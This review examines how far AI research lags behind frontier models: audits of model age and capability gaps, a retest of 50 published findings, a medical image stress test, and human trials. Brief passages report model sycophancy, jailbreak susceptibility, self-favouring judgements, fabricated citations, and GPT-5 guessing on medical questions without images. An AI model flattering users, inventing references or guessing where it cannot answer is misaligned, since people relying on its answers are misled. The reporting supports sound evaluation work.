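A reasoning model can do much worse with its reasoning switched off. Researchers tested a reasoning model in 524 of the full texts, but stated whether reasoning was on in only 111 of them (21.2%). In abstracts, the figure is 2.2%. Researchers described their prompting strategy in 71.9% of full texts, but when the model was capable of using tools, they stated whether it had any in only 5.6%. Just 36 of 3,052 papers report every setting that applied to their model. When a setting isn't reported, readers can't tell whether the researchers chose it well.

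Gringras and Salahshoor use SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, to illustrate how far a score could fall. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and apply nine downgrades, such as turning off reasoning and removing tools, which together reduce it to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps come from direct comparisons on that test, and each of those also switches to an older model. The other six are interpolated from similar experiments. The calculation shows how several modest losses can multiply, but it doesn't estimate the loss in a typical study.

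Many abstracts also make class-level claims, about "AI" or "language models" in general, without specifying which models they cover. DeepSeek classified about 42% of abstracts as making such claims, but it had missed about a quarter of the class-level claims that the human coders identified. Correcting for its errors raises the estimate to 52.5%, with a range of 47.3% to 57.9%. The odds of a class-level claim rose by 23% per publication year, enough to raise a share of 50% to about 55% in one year.

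Some of these claims are justified. The count includes any paper whose abstract refers to "language models", whether it tested ten frontier models or only GPT-3.5 Turbo. To find the more worrying cases, Gringras and Salahshoor looked for papers with three faults: a model at least 12 points behind, poor or unreported elicitation, and a class-level claim without a human comparison. In the fields where they expected a human comparison, 8.9% of papers had all three. But the result depends heavily on the definitions. It rises to 36.8% if either a class-level claim or a missing human comparison is enough for the third fault. If the second fault instead requires a paper to fail on all three of reasoning, tools and scaffolding (the software built around the model), only one paper in 9,434 qualifies.

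### Papers that report failure

Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that papers reporting AI failures used weaker models than papers reporting successes, though they had expected this. After adjusting for field, year and journal, they estimated that models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier than models in positive ones, with a confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away.

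This null result may come from opposite patterns cancelling out. In journals, negative papers used models 0.90 points further behind the frontier, while on the preprint site arXiv they used models 1.72 points closer to it. Gringras and Salahshoor ran 14 versions of the test without adjusting for the number of attempts, so either pattern could be due to chance. DeepSeek also sometimes misjudged whether a conclusion was negative, which could hide a small difference. Both differences are small compared with the overall gap, and there is no good evidence that sceptical researchers pick weaker models.

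Old models are a bigger problem for findings that AI can't do something, because a newer model may be able to do it. A finding that AI can do something remains true when newer models come out. Two papers with the same gap can therefore differ in how well their conclusions hold up.

A finding can be correct even if the model tested was far behind the frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the experiments, so they can't tell which conclusions would change with a better model.

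### How old the models are

Other researchers have measured lag in calendar time, which avoids the ECI's assumptions and usually the need to guess a test date. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that evaluated general-purpose language models. At publication, the newest identifiable model in the median paper was 474 days old, or nearly 16 months. Where Gabashvili could identify a successor model, 91% of the papers came out after its release.

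The models in medical studies are similarly old. Kim, Landman and Sundaram analysed 5,343 medical publications for a 2026 article in the *Journal of Endourology* and found a median model age of 14.2 months, according to Gabashvili. Newer releases were available for 94% of the papers. The health-related papers in Gabashvili's sample had the same median, although the two studies chose their papers differently.

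The lag in medicine has grown. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) draws on 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature. In the 5,775 records with a datable model, the mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

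Some of that rise is automatic, because a model that researchers keep using gets three months older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept their 2023 mix of model families. Switching to newer families offset 56% of the drift. As in the Frontier Lag audit, researchers were updating their models, but too slowly to keep up.

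These figures share a weakness with the audit. Bin Tareaf and colleagues group "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, and the 2,070 records that name either have a median lag of eight quarters. Someone using ChatGPT in 2025 was probably using a much newer model, so the true lag is likely to be shorter. But they also date each model family by its latest release before publication, which understates the lag if the researchers tested an earlier version.

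### Where the delay builds up

*AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (Axios, 2026) gives the usual explanation for outdated findings, that study, writing and peer review all take time. Peer review is the easiest to blame because a journal can hold a finished paper for months. Gabashvili checked how much it contributes to the delay, using 545 journal articles that gave the date the journal received the manuscript.

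The median model was already 299 days old when the manuscript was submitted, and the median time from submission to publication was 137 days. Of the 494 articles published after the release of a successor to the model they tested, 398 (80.6%) tested a model that had already been superseded at submission. Publishing on the day of submission would have prevented this only for the other 96.

Gabashvili also compared the quarter of articles with the oldest models for their year with the quarter that had the newest. The average difference in model age was 719 days at publication, and 606 of those days had built up before the journal received the paper.

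Peer review may still account for some of that earlier delay. When a journal rejects a paper, the next journal to receive it records a new receipt date, so the months at the first journal count as time before submission. Gabashvili also found receipt dates for only a third of the journal articles. The dates don't show how much of the 299 days came from choosing an old model, collecting data, writing or earlier rejections.

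Gabashvili tested whether more laborious research explains the delay. At submission or preprint posting, the median model was 314.5 days old in studies with human markers and 261 days old in those with automated marking. After adjustment, the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the effect of a study's complexity. However, Gabashvili could tell whether humans or software had done the marking in only 40% of cases, so the analysis may have missed a real effect.

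Randomised trials lag furthest among the empirical designs in the medical data. According to Bin Tareaf and colleagues, the median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with 3 months for the median preprint. They attribute the difference to the choice of model rather than the length of trials. Of the 58 trials that named a model, 62% tested a family that had no releases since 2023, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still receiving updates, trials and preprints had almost the same lag.

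The evidence doesn't clearly separate those two explanations. Suppose a team began a trial with GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when it was a reasonable choice, and published in 2025. By then GPT-3.5 counted as a discontinued family, so a slow trial would look like a poor choice of model. A team that began with GPT-4 would get credit for later GPT-4 releases that its participants never used, which would hide some of the delay. The comparison within active families also includes only 22 trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues are right that trial designers could plan for a newer model, but they haven't shown that trial length doesn't matter.

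### Why preprints differ

Preprints avoid the 137 days between a journal receiving a manuscript and publishing it, but they also test newer models when age is measured at submission. Gabashvili found that the median model age was 218 days when researchers posted a preprint and 299 days when a journal received a manuscript. After adjusting for the year and for how the papers were found, the average difference was 109 days.

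The difference disappeared in a second analysis with more adjustments, including one for which model the researchers tested. Adjusting for the model is questionable because a model's identity fixes its release date. If people who post preprints choose newer models, this adjustment removes that difference. The two groups also contain different papers, so preprint authors may work in faster-moving fields or on projects that need less approval.

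The Frontier Lag audit shows a similar pattern, with a median gap of 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for arXiv papers. Assuming a 180-day delay between testing and publication probably exaggerates the contrast, because it makes the gap look too small for a preprint posted a month after testing and too large for a journal article that took a year to appear.

A preprint's posting date is a poor guide to the age of the models it tested. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 varied, hand-picked publications and found a median model age of 56 days for preprints and 395 days for journal articles. Yet in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest model tested was between 455 and 722 days old. The sample is too small and selective to show what is typical.

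### Age, generations and capability

The calendar studies find a typical lag of well over a year, while the headline gap in the Frontier Lag audit is equivalent to nine months. Part of the difference arises because the calendar studies measure a model's age at publication, whereas Gringras and Salahshoor measure the gap at the estimated date of testing, usually six months earlier. Age and capability can also move in opposite directions, as a comparison of the audit with Gabashvili's data shows.

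| Year of publication | Median gap in the audit (ECI points) | Median model age in Gabashvili's data | Papers published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12.63 | 246 days | 69% |
| 2024 | 2.21 | 482 days | 90% |
| 2025 | 14.01 (includes early 2026) | 557 days | 92% |
| 2026 | included above | 531 days | 97% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the median age of the tested models almost doubled, while their capability gap to the frontier shrank by more than 10 points. The two samples differ, but the pattern is plausible given GPT-4's history. GPT-4o came out fourteen months after GPT-4 and scored only 3 points higher on the ECI. A researcher who tested GPT-4 in early 2024 was using an old model that was still close to the best. Between 2024 and 2025, the median age rose by only 75 days, but reasoning models had raised the frontier and the gap became far larger.

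In 2026 the median age of the models fell slightly, but the share of papers whose model had been overtaken by a successor rose to 97%, which suggests that developers were replacing models faster. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also measured the lag in generations. Randomised trials were 2.81 generations behind the frontier, compared with 1.73 for preprints. The study designs ranked in a similar, but not identical, order by age.

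Age and generation counts can both miss how weak a model is. On the day of its release, GPT-5 nano was zero days old and zero generations behind, but it was well short of GPT-5 in capability. Only a capability measure such as the ECI would show the difference. Age is better for studying delay because it doesn't require judging which model is stronger, and a generation count quickly shows whether a model has a successor.

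All three measures miss what Iacono calls system distance, meaning changes in the reasoning effort, tools and other software around a model. A study that ran the newest frontier model on its release day with reasoning off would have a lag of zero on every measure.

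## Repeating 50 published findings on 20 newer models

The Frontier Lag audit left open which published findings would still hold for newer models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about large language models (LLMs) on 20 models from eight developers. The models were released between July 2024 and September 2026 and include both large and small models, with open and closed weights. By the end of that period, 22 of the 50 findings had largely disappeared and another 17 had become clearly weaker.

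For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the same setup on every model, measured the size of the effect, and fitted a trend line against the models' release dates. They then compared the line's value on 30 September 2026 with the effect in the original paper:

relative effect size = fitted effect in September 2026 / effect in the original paper

Suppose a paper reported that a model dropped a correct answer in 50% of cases when the user objected. The relative effect size is 0.5 if the trend line reaches 25% by September 2026, and 0.1 if it reaches 5%. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the paper, and a value below zero means it has reversed.

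A finding has expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains. It has weakened if more than a fifth remains but the effect is well below the original. It persists if the effect is about as strong as the original, and has strengthened if the effect is stronger.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in other number bases, missing facts in the middle of long documents, fabricating citations |
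| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Failing at questions that require combining two facts, judging longer answers to be better, inventing names of software packages, giving in to jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring a model's own answers when judging, praising whatever the user prefers, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

Most of the findings had expired or weakened within 15 months of publication. Because that figure covers both verdicts, it isn't the typical time for a finding to expire. Turner (2026) overstates the result in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study, by saying that most claims fail within a few months. Fewer than half of the findings expired, and 15 months is longer than a few months. The count also starts late, at publication, when the model tested in a typical study is already more than a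 year old.

The 44% isn't an annual rate either. Queen and Zou judged every finding on the same date, so a claim from 2023 had about three years to expire and a later one had less. The sample is also small. Even if the 50 were a random sample of all findings about language models, the 95% confidence interval for the share that expired would be about 31% to 58%.

### Fabricated citations

In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews and checked whether each cited work existed. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. The result supported a warning that many people still repeat, that AI makes up its references.

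Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They found that these models rarely fabricate citations, though some others still do. Turner describes frontier models' fabrication rate as at or approaching zero.

A finding could count as "expired" with a much worse result than that. If the effect is the share of citations that are fake, the threshold is a fifth of 55%, or 11%, so a literature review with 30 references could contain three invented ones. That threshold might be reasonable for deciding whether an old paper describes current models, but a student who hands in the review needs a rate much closer to zero.

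Fabricated citations also remained common in published work. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large repositories, including arXiv and PubMed Central. References to works that don't exist rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and Yin's conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932. They were especially common in fields that adopted AI quickly and in manuscripts whose wording suggested AI assistance.

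These results are compatible because they measure different things. Queen and Zou measured how often a given model invents a reference. The number of invented references in published papers also depends on how many authors use AI, which models they use, and whether they check the output, so it can rise even while the rate for each model falls. The dates differ too, since someone who published a paper in 2025 can't have used a model from September 2026 and may have used one from 2023.

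The claim that language models fabricate half their citations is therefore out of date, but scientific papers still contained AI-fabricated citations in 2025 and probably do now. Yin found that preprint moderation and journal publication catch only a fraction of the errors, so it would be a mistake for editors to stop checking references because the original finding is out of date.

### Would a newer model still fail?

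Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life" because a better system may appear a week after publication. Readers often object to any reported failure on these grounds, saying that the researchers used an old model and a newer one would not fail.

The retest gives a rough base rate for judging that objection. Newer models showed the reported behavior less in 39 of the 50 findings (78%) and had almost stopped showing it in 22 (44%). An objection that newer models do something less is therefore probably right, but an objection that they have almost stopped doing it would have been wrong for most of the findings.

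Turner describes a case where the objection is strong. A paper in *PLOS One* from April 2026 reported that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. According to its methods section, the AI was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The paper acknowledges this limitation, and Turner objects only to extending the result to generative AI in general. Newer models can often answer exam questions that older ones failed, so a reader in late 2026 should doubt that the result still holds unless someone reproduces it with newer models.

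The objection is weaker for findings about models' preferences and judgement, which make up most of the 11 that persisted or strengthened. A plausible reason is that developers can easily detect a wrong sum and train against it, but they have no answer key to show that a model rates its own essays too highly. Training on human approval may even encourage some of these habits, such as praising whatever the user likes.

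Findings that survived are likely to be about preferences or judgement, but this pattern is too loose to use as a rule. Of the ten findings about models as judges, reviewers and raters, three (30%) persisted or strengthened and seven expired or weakened. Of the other 40 findings, eight (20%) persisted or strengthened. With so few findings, the difference between 30% and 20% could easily be due to chance.

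Similar behaviours also moved in opposite directions. Models have largely stopped abandoning correct answers when a user challenges them but have become more inclined to praise what the user prefers, and researchers call both behaviours sycophancy. The finding that models prefer abstracts written by AI has reversed, even though it concerns a preference. Models also pick random numbers more unevenly than before, although this looks more like a lack of ability. A small retest is a better way to check whether a particular finding still holds than deciding which category it belongs to.

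### The medical stress test

*The Illusion of Readiness* shows how the objection can be partly right. In this preprint, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on medical questions that come with images, such as X-rays and photographs of skin, and argued that high benchmark scores hide serious weaknesses. After *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026, commenters dismissed it because its models were old. The newest, GPT-5, was about a month old when the preprint came out in September 2025 and ten months old when the journal published the study.

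Gu and colleagues tested whether models use the images to reach their answers. In one test, they took 175 questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) benchmark, all of which clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image, and removed the images. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score 20%. In another test, they replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct.

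| Model | 175 questions, with image | Same questions, image removed | 40 questions, original image | Same questions, image swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 3% | 37% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 59% | 34% | 72% | 38% |
| o3 | 62% | 38% | 77% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 37% | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 38% | 83% | 52% |

The study offers a small test of the objection because it includes both GPT-4o and GPT-5, which came out 15 months later. The objection holds for accuracy, since GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4o on the 175 questions with their images. But GPT-5 was worse at recognising when it couldn't answer. When the images were missing, it guessed, while GPT-4o usually refused to answer, which is why GPT-4o scored below chance. A doctor might well prefer the older model's behaviour.

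The prompt accounts for some of this. Gu and colleagues told the models to reply with only the number and content of an option, which discourages a model from pointing out that the image is missing. They also tried replacing one wrong option with "Unknown". Models that used it to abstain would have scored lower, but of the four newer models, only o3's score fell. GPT-5's rose from 38% to 43%, apparently because it dismissed "Unknown" and had one fewer wrong answer to consider. But nobody had told the models that "Unknown" was an acceptable reply, so the result doesn't show what they would do if a clinic instructed them to flag missing images.

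Gu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 beat chance without seeing anything because it used patterns in how such questions are written, or had memorised some of the questions, many of which are available online. Their next experiment fits both explanations. When they replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20%, the level expected by chance, so it had apparently been relying on the original options.

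The evidence that newer models are more brittle is less convincing. GPT-5 lost 32 points when the researchers swapped the images, while GPT-4o gained 5. But GPT-4o got only 37% right with the original images, so its score had less room to fall, and GPT-5 still scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o after the swap. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement images may also have been harder to read. Their overall robustness score also treats refusals inconsistently, because refusing to answer without an image lowers a model's score on one of the component tests and raises it on another.

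Some of the study's conclusions don't depend on the age of the models. On a similar set of questions from the journal *JAMA*, GPT-5 scored 87% with the images and 83% without them. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmark also judged that most of its questions could be answered from the text. A benchmark with this flaw can't show that a model reads medical images, however good the model is.

Another evaluation in *Nature Medicine* that June did use newer models. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, it compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two specialised clinical tools, and the general-purpose models did better on several medical benchmarks. This suggests that medical performance has kept improving, but it doesn't address Gu and colleagues' objection that high scores on such benchmarks can come from shortcuts.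 Addressing it would require running the same stress tests on current models, preferably with new questions and explicit permission to abstain.

### Famous findings and hidden failures

Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, which probably stop holding for newer models sooner than obscure ones do. Finlayson told Axios that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems". A developer has a strong reason to fix a widely mocked fault, such as a chatbot miscounting the letters in "strawberry", but a failure described only in a little-read paper about Portuguese tax forms might last for years.

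A finding can also shrink without any change in the models. Striking results attract citations, and some are striking partly by luck, so repeating those experiments on the original models would probably give smaller effects. Since Queen and Zou compare new effects with the published ones, any luck in the original would look like fading. They ran reproduction checks, which should reduce this problem. Because of both kinds of selection, 44% is probably too high as an estimate for language-model findings in general, though nobody knows by how much.

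The trend line can also hide models that still fail. Queen and Zou say that a finding can expire even if the effect remains strong in some models. Suppose four of the five newest models never fabricate a citation and the fifth fabricates 40% of them. The average is 8%, below the 11% cut-off, but anyone using the fifth model would see a problem nearly as bad as the one Walters and Wilder reported. The slope may also reflect the mix of models, since the panel contains both large and small ones and their proportions could change over time.

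Another problem is that some test questions have spread online. A newer model may have learned from its training data that "strawberry" contains three r's and still miscount the letters in a less famous word. Reusing the original questions allows an exact comparison with the old paper, but it can make a failure look fixed when the model only gets the published examples right. Evaluators can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. The citation test is less vulnerable, because a request for a literature review has no single answer to memorise.

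### Retesting in waves

Researchers who retest a finding years later have to take their baseline from the original paper, often because the developer has withdrawn the old model. They can avoid this by testing the leading models of the day at regular intervals with the same protocol. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) did this for logical reasoning, testing three models from each of December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025.

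McGinness and Baumgartner used PrOntoQA, a program that generates true-or-false logic problems. A problem might state that every cat is a reptile and that Rex is a cat, add some irrelevant facts, and ask whether Rex is a reptile. The false premises prevent a model from relying on facts about real cats. They generated 300 problems that take one, two or three steps to solve, and tried six prompts. The simplest prompt gave only the problem. Others told the model to reason step by step, or taught it a strategy such as working from the facts towards the question ("bottom up") or from the question back to the facts ("top down").

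| Wave | Best score with the plain prompt | Best score with any prompt |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 83% (GPT-4) | 98.7% (GPT-4) |
| September 2024 | 93.3% (GPT-4o) | 98.3% (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| June 2025 | 98.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 100% (o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The best models appear to have improved steadily when tested with the plain prompt alone, but GPT-4 was already almost perfect in 2023 with the most helpful prompt. (Choosing the best of six prompts after seeing the results slightly inflates every model's score.) Researchers who tested GPT-4 only with the plain prompt could have reported that it gets one problem in six wrong, and anyone repeating the test in 2024 would have attributed the improvement to a more capable model.

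Answer length helps explain what changed. GPT-4 replied to the plain prompt with about two tokens, essentially "True" or "False". GPT-4o wrote about 300, working through the problem without being told to. McGinness and Baumgartner conclude that most of the improvement between the first two waves came from building step-by-step reasoning into the models' training or hidden instructions. The results for Llama 3.1 405B support this explanation. It usually gave short answers to the plain prompt and scored 73%, but reached 98% when taught the bottom-up strategy.

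The repeated tests also showed progress that accuracy alone would not have shown. When McGinness and Baumgartner asked GPT-4 to reason from the top down, it got 98.7% of the problems right, but only 46% of those correct answers followed the requested order. In 2025, 97% of DeepSeek R1's correct answers did. Users who need to check a model's reasoning would notice that improvement, even though accuracy had hardly changed.

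Fresh problems reduce the risk that models have memorised the answers, and a separate check found no sign that contamination explained the near-perfect scores of the 2025 frontier models. But the study covers only one skill, while Queen and Zou covered 50 findings. Three waves are also too few to establish the shape of a trend, and the averages depend on which models count as leading. The first wave includes GPT-3, which lowers that wave's average because it scored only 47% with the plain prompt, so comparing averages would exaggerate progress at the frontier. Technical faults and limited resources also left some results incomplete. With the bottom-up prompt, o3 completed only 123 of the 300 problems.

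Even this careful study leaves one model's identity unclear, because McGinness and Baumgartner list Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models for September 2024 but label the results "Claude Opus". Someone planning a fourth wave would need to know which model they used. They would also need harder problems, because a model can't improve on 100%. PrOntoQA can generate problems with more steps, and running these alongside the original set would leave room for improvement while preserving the comparison with 2023.

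## Three trials with people, published after newer models had come out

McGinness and Baumgartner could give their logic problems to new models as they came out because a program generated the problems and the study needed no participants. A randomised trial with people is much harder to repeat. Researchers recruit volunteers, assign them at random to work with or without AI, and compare the results. They normally use the same model throughout, while developers release new ones during the sessions, analysis and peer review.

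Bin Tareaf and colleagues report that a medical trial takes one to two years from design to publication, while developers replace a model family every six to nine months. At that rate, the model in a trial will have had one to four successors by the time the results appear. Most of the medical trials in their study used a discontinued model family, so teams could start with a newer one, but the delay before publication would remain.

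Three well-known trials all came out after a newer model had appeared.

| Trial | When people used the AI | Main models | Published | A newer model by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice (Oxford) | Late 2024 | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | February 2026 | GPT-5.2 |
| Software development (METR) | February to June 2025 | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Laboratory biology (Active Site) | June to August 2025 | Several from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | February 2026 | GPT-5.2 |

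METR skipped peer review and published within about a month of its last data, and its main models still had a successor.

### The Oxford trial of chatbots for medical advice

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 1,298 online participants, selected to match the demographics of UK adults. Doctors wrote medical scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly out of breath. Participants read a scenario, tried to identify the problem, and chose what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine.

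According to VentureBeat, the researchers chose GPT-4o because it was popular, Meta's Llama 3 because its weights are open, and Cohere's Command R+ because it can search the web. Capability wasn't among the reasons. The models were state-of-the-art when the study took place in late 2024, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, although OpenAI had released its first reasoning models that September. Popularity was still a good reason to include GPT-4o in a trial about the general public.

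The team also gave ten scenarios directly to the models, which identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action just over 56% of the time. People using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. The control group identified the condition more often, over 40% of the time, and the chatbot users were no better at choosing the right action.

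Axios reported that Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, pointed out that participants had used only those three models. By then OpenAI had upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. Even the earlier GPT-5 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4o on the ECI, which is about 18 months of progress at the frontier's recent rate. OpenAI raised the same objection in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. A spokesperson said it had phased out the tested model and that, according to internal data, its current models were significantly better at health questions.

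Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that medical knowledge didn't limit the chatbots: "The problem was interaction with people." The results support his explanation for diagnosis, where the models had only 5 points left to gain when working alone, but scored about 60 points lower when people used them. His explanation is weaker for the choice of action. The models were wrong 44% of the time on their own, and the score fell only another 12 points when people used them, so a model with better judgement could make a large difference.

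Even on diagnosis, Mahdi and Roose could both be right, because how people and a chatbot interact depends partly on the model. In about half of the failed conversations, according to The Star, participants had left out important information. One reported severe stomach pains without saying where or how often, and the chatbot suggested indigestion when the correct answer was gallstones. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Andrew Bean, the lead author, says in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). But Bean thinks chatbots should ask for the missing details, as a doctor would.

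OpenAI says its current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the earlier version. That would address the failure the Oxford team found, but the figure is relative, so it doesn't show how often the models ask. If the old model asked in 2% of conversations, the new one would ask in 12%. The figure also doesn't show whether the models ask the right question or whether people then make better decisions.

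### What evidence would settle the dispute

A new trial could randomly assign people to use GPT-4o, a current model or a search engine, with the original scenarios and some new ones in case the originals are in the training data. If people using the current model did much better than both other groups, Roose's objection would hold for this result. If the current model did well on its own but its users still did no better than people with a search engine, the interaction problem would have persisted with the newer model.

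Another group could use the current model with an instruction to ask about missing symptoms before giving advice. If that group did well and the group with default settings did badly, the problem would be how developers set up the chatbot, since the model could hold a useful conversation when told to.

Software can't easily replace the participants. The Oxford team also had chatbots play the patients, and *Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025) reports that the models did quite well at diagnosing other chatbots. A simulated patient probably gives a fuller and better-ordered account than a worried person does. Researchers could send the participants' recorded opening messages to a newer model and have doctors judge its first reply, but they couldn't continue the conversation, because nobody knows what the person would have typed next.

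Nobody appears to have run the full comparison, but two tests without participants give some evidence about newer models. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 real cases that people had described in an online community. They asked each model ten times per case whether the person needed emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. GPT-5.2 with reasoning on was right 52% of the time, compared with 69% for the older o4-mini-high.

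This is evidence against assuming that a newer model gives better advice about where to seek care. But in 216 of its 217 errors, GPT-5.2 recommended more urgent care than the person needed, which wastes time and money but is usually safer than the opposite error. The set also contained only two emergencies, so it provides little evidence of how well any model recognises them.

The opposite error appeared in a test of ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), it failed to send users to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that clinicians thought required it. The two tests used different cases and products, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that OpenAI hadn't solved this part of the problem by early 2026. GPT-6 came out later that year, so the tests can't show whether OpenAI has solved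 it since.

### METR's trial with software developers

METR tested whether AI speeds up expert programmers on their own work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had spent an average of five years on large open-source projects. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Most tasks were therefore defined before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed.

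When AI was allowed, developers could pick any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR calculated the effect as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Jobs took 19% longer with AI than without it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

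Becker and colleagues wrote that this result doesn't imply that future models will fail to speed up developers in the same setting, or that the AI of the time wasn't useful elsewhere. Better prompts or better software around the same models might have produced a speed-up. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although METR gave them basic training. The team examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to experts working on mature projects they know well.

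In August 2025 METR began a second experiment, using the latest tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It published the results in February 2026 and warned readers not to rely on them (METR, 2026).

| Group | Time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
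| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect. METR's larger worry was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

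To see how this biases the estimate, suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI would cut the time by 60% on five of them and make no difference to the others, so its average saving is 30%. If the developer withholds three of the tasks where AI helps, the trial includes two tasks with a 60% saving and five with none, and the average falls to 17%. The coin flip still assigns the remaining seven tasks fairly, but they no longer represent the developer's work.

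METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimate is probably too low. But it describes the data as "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

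Even without those faults, the shift from 19% longer to 18% shorter couldn't be credited to better models alone. Only ten of the 16 original developers came back, they had more practice with AI, and they were choosing different tasks for less money. METR compared AI with no AI in each period, but never randomly assigned people to old and new models in the same period.

### The biology trial with novices

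Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. Biosecurity specialists care because some of the same skills could help a person cause harm. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked without human guidance in four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All had internet access, but AI tools were blocked for 76 of them and available to the other 77.

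Participants in the trial's AI group could use any of the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. When GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, the team added GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 for the last five. Everyone in the AI group got the new models at the same time, so the comparison with the internet group stayed fair. But it can't show whether the new models helped more than the old ones, and the new models came too late to affect the final result much.

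The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not significant. But with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

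The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, just short of statistical significance. Participants with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. An analysis that the team devised after the trial pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

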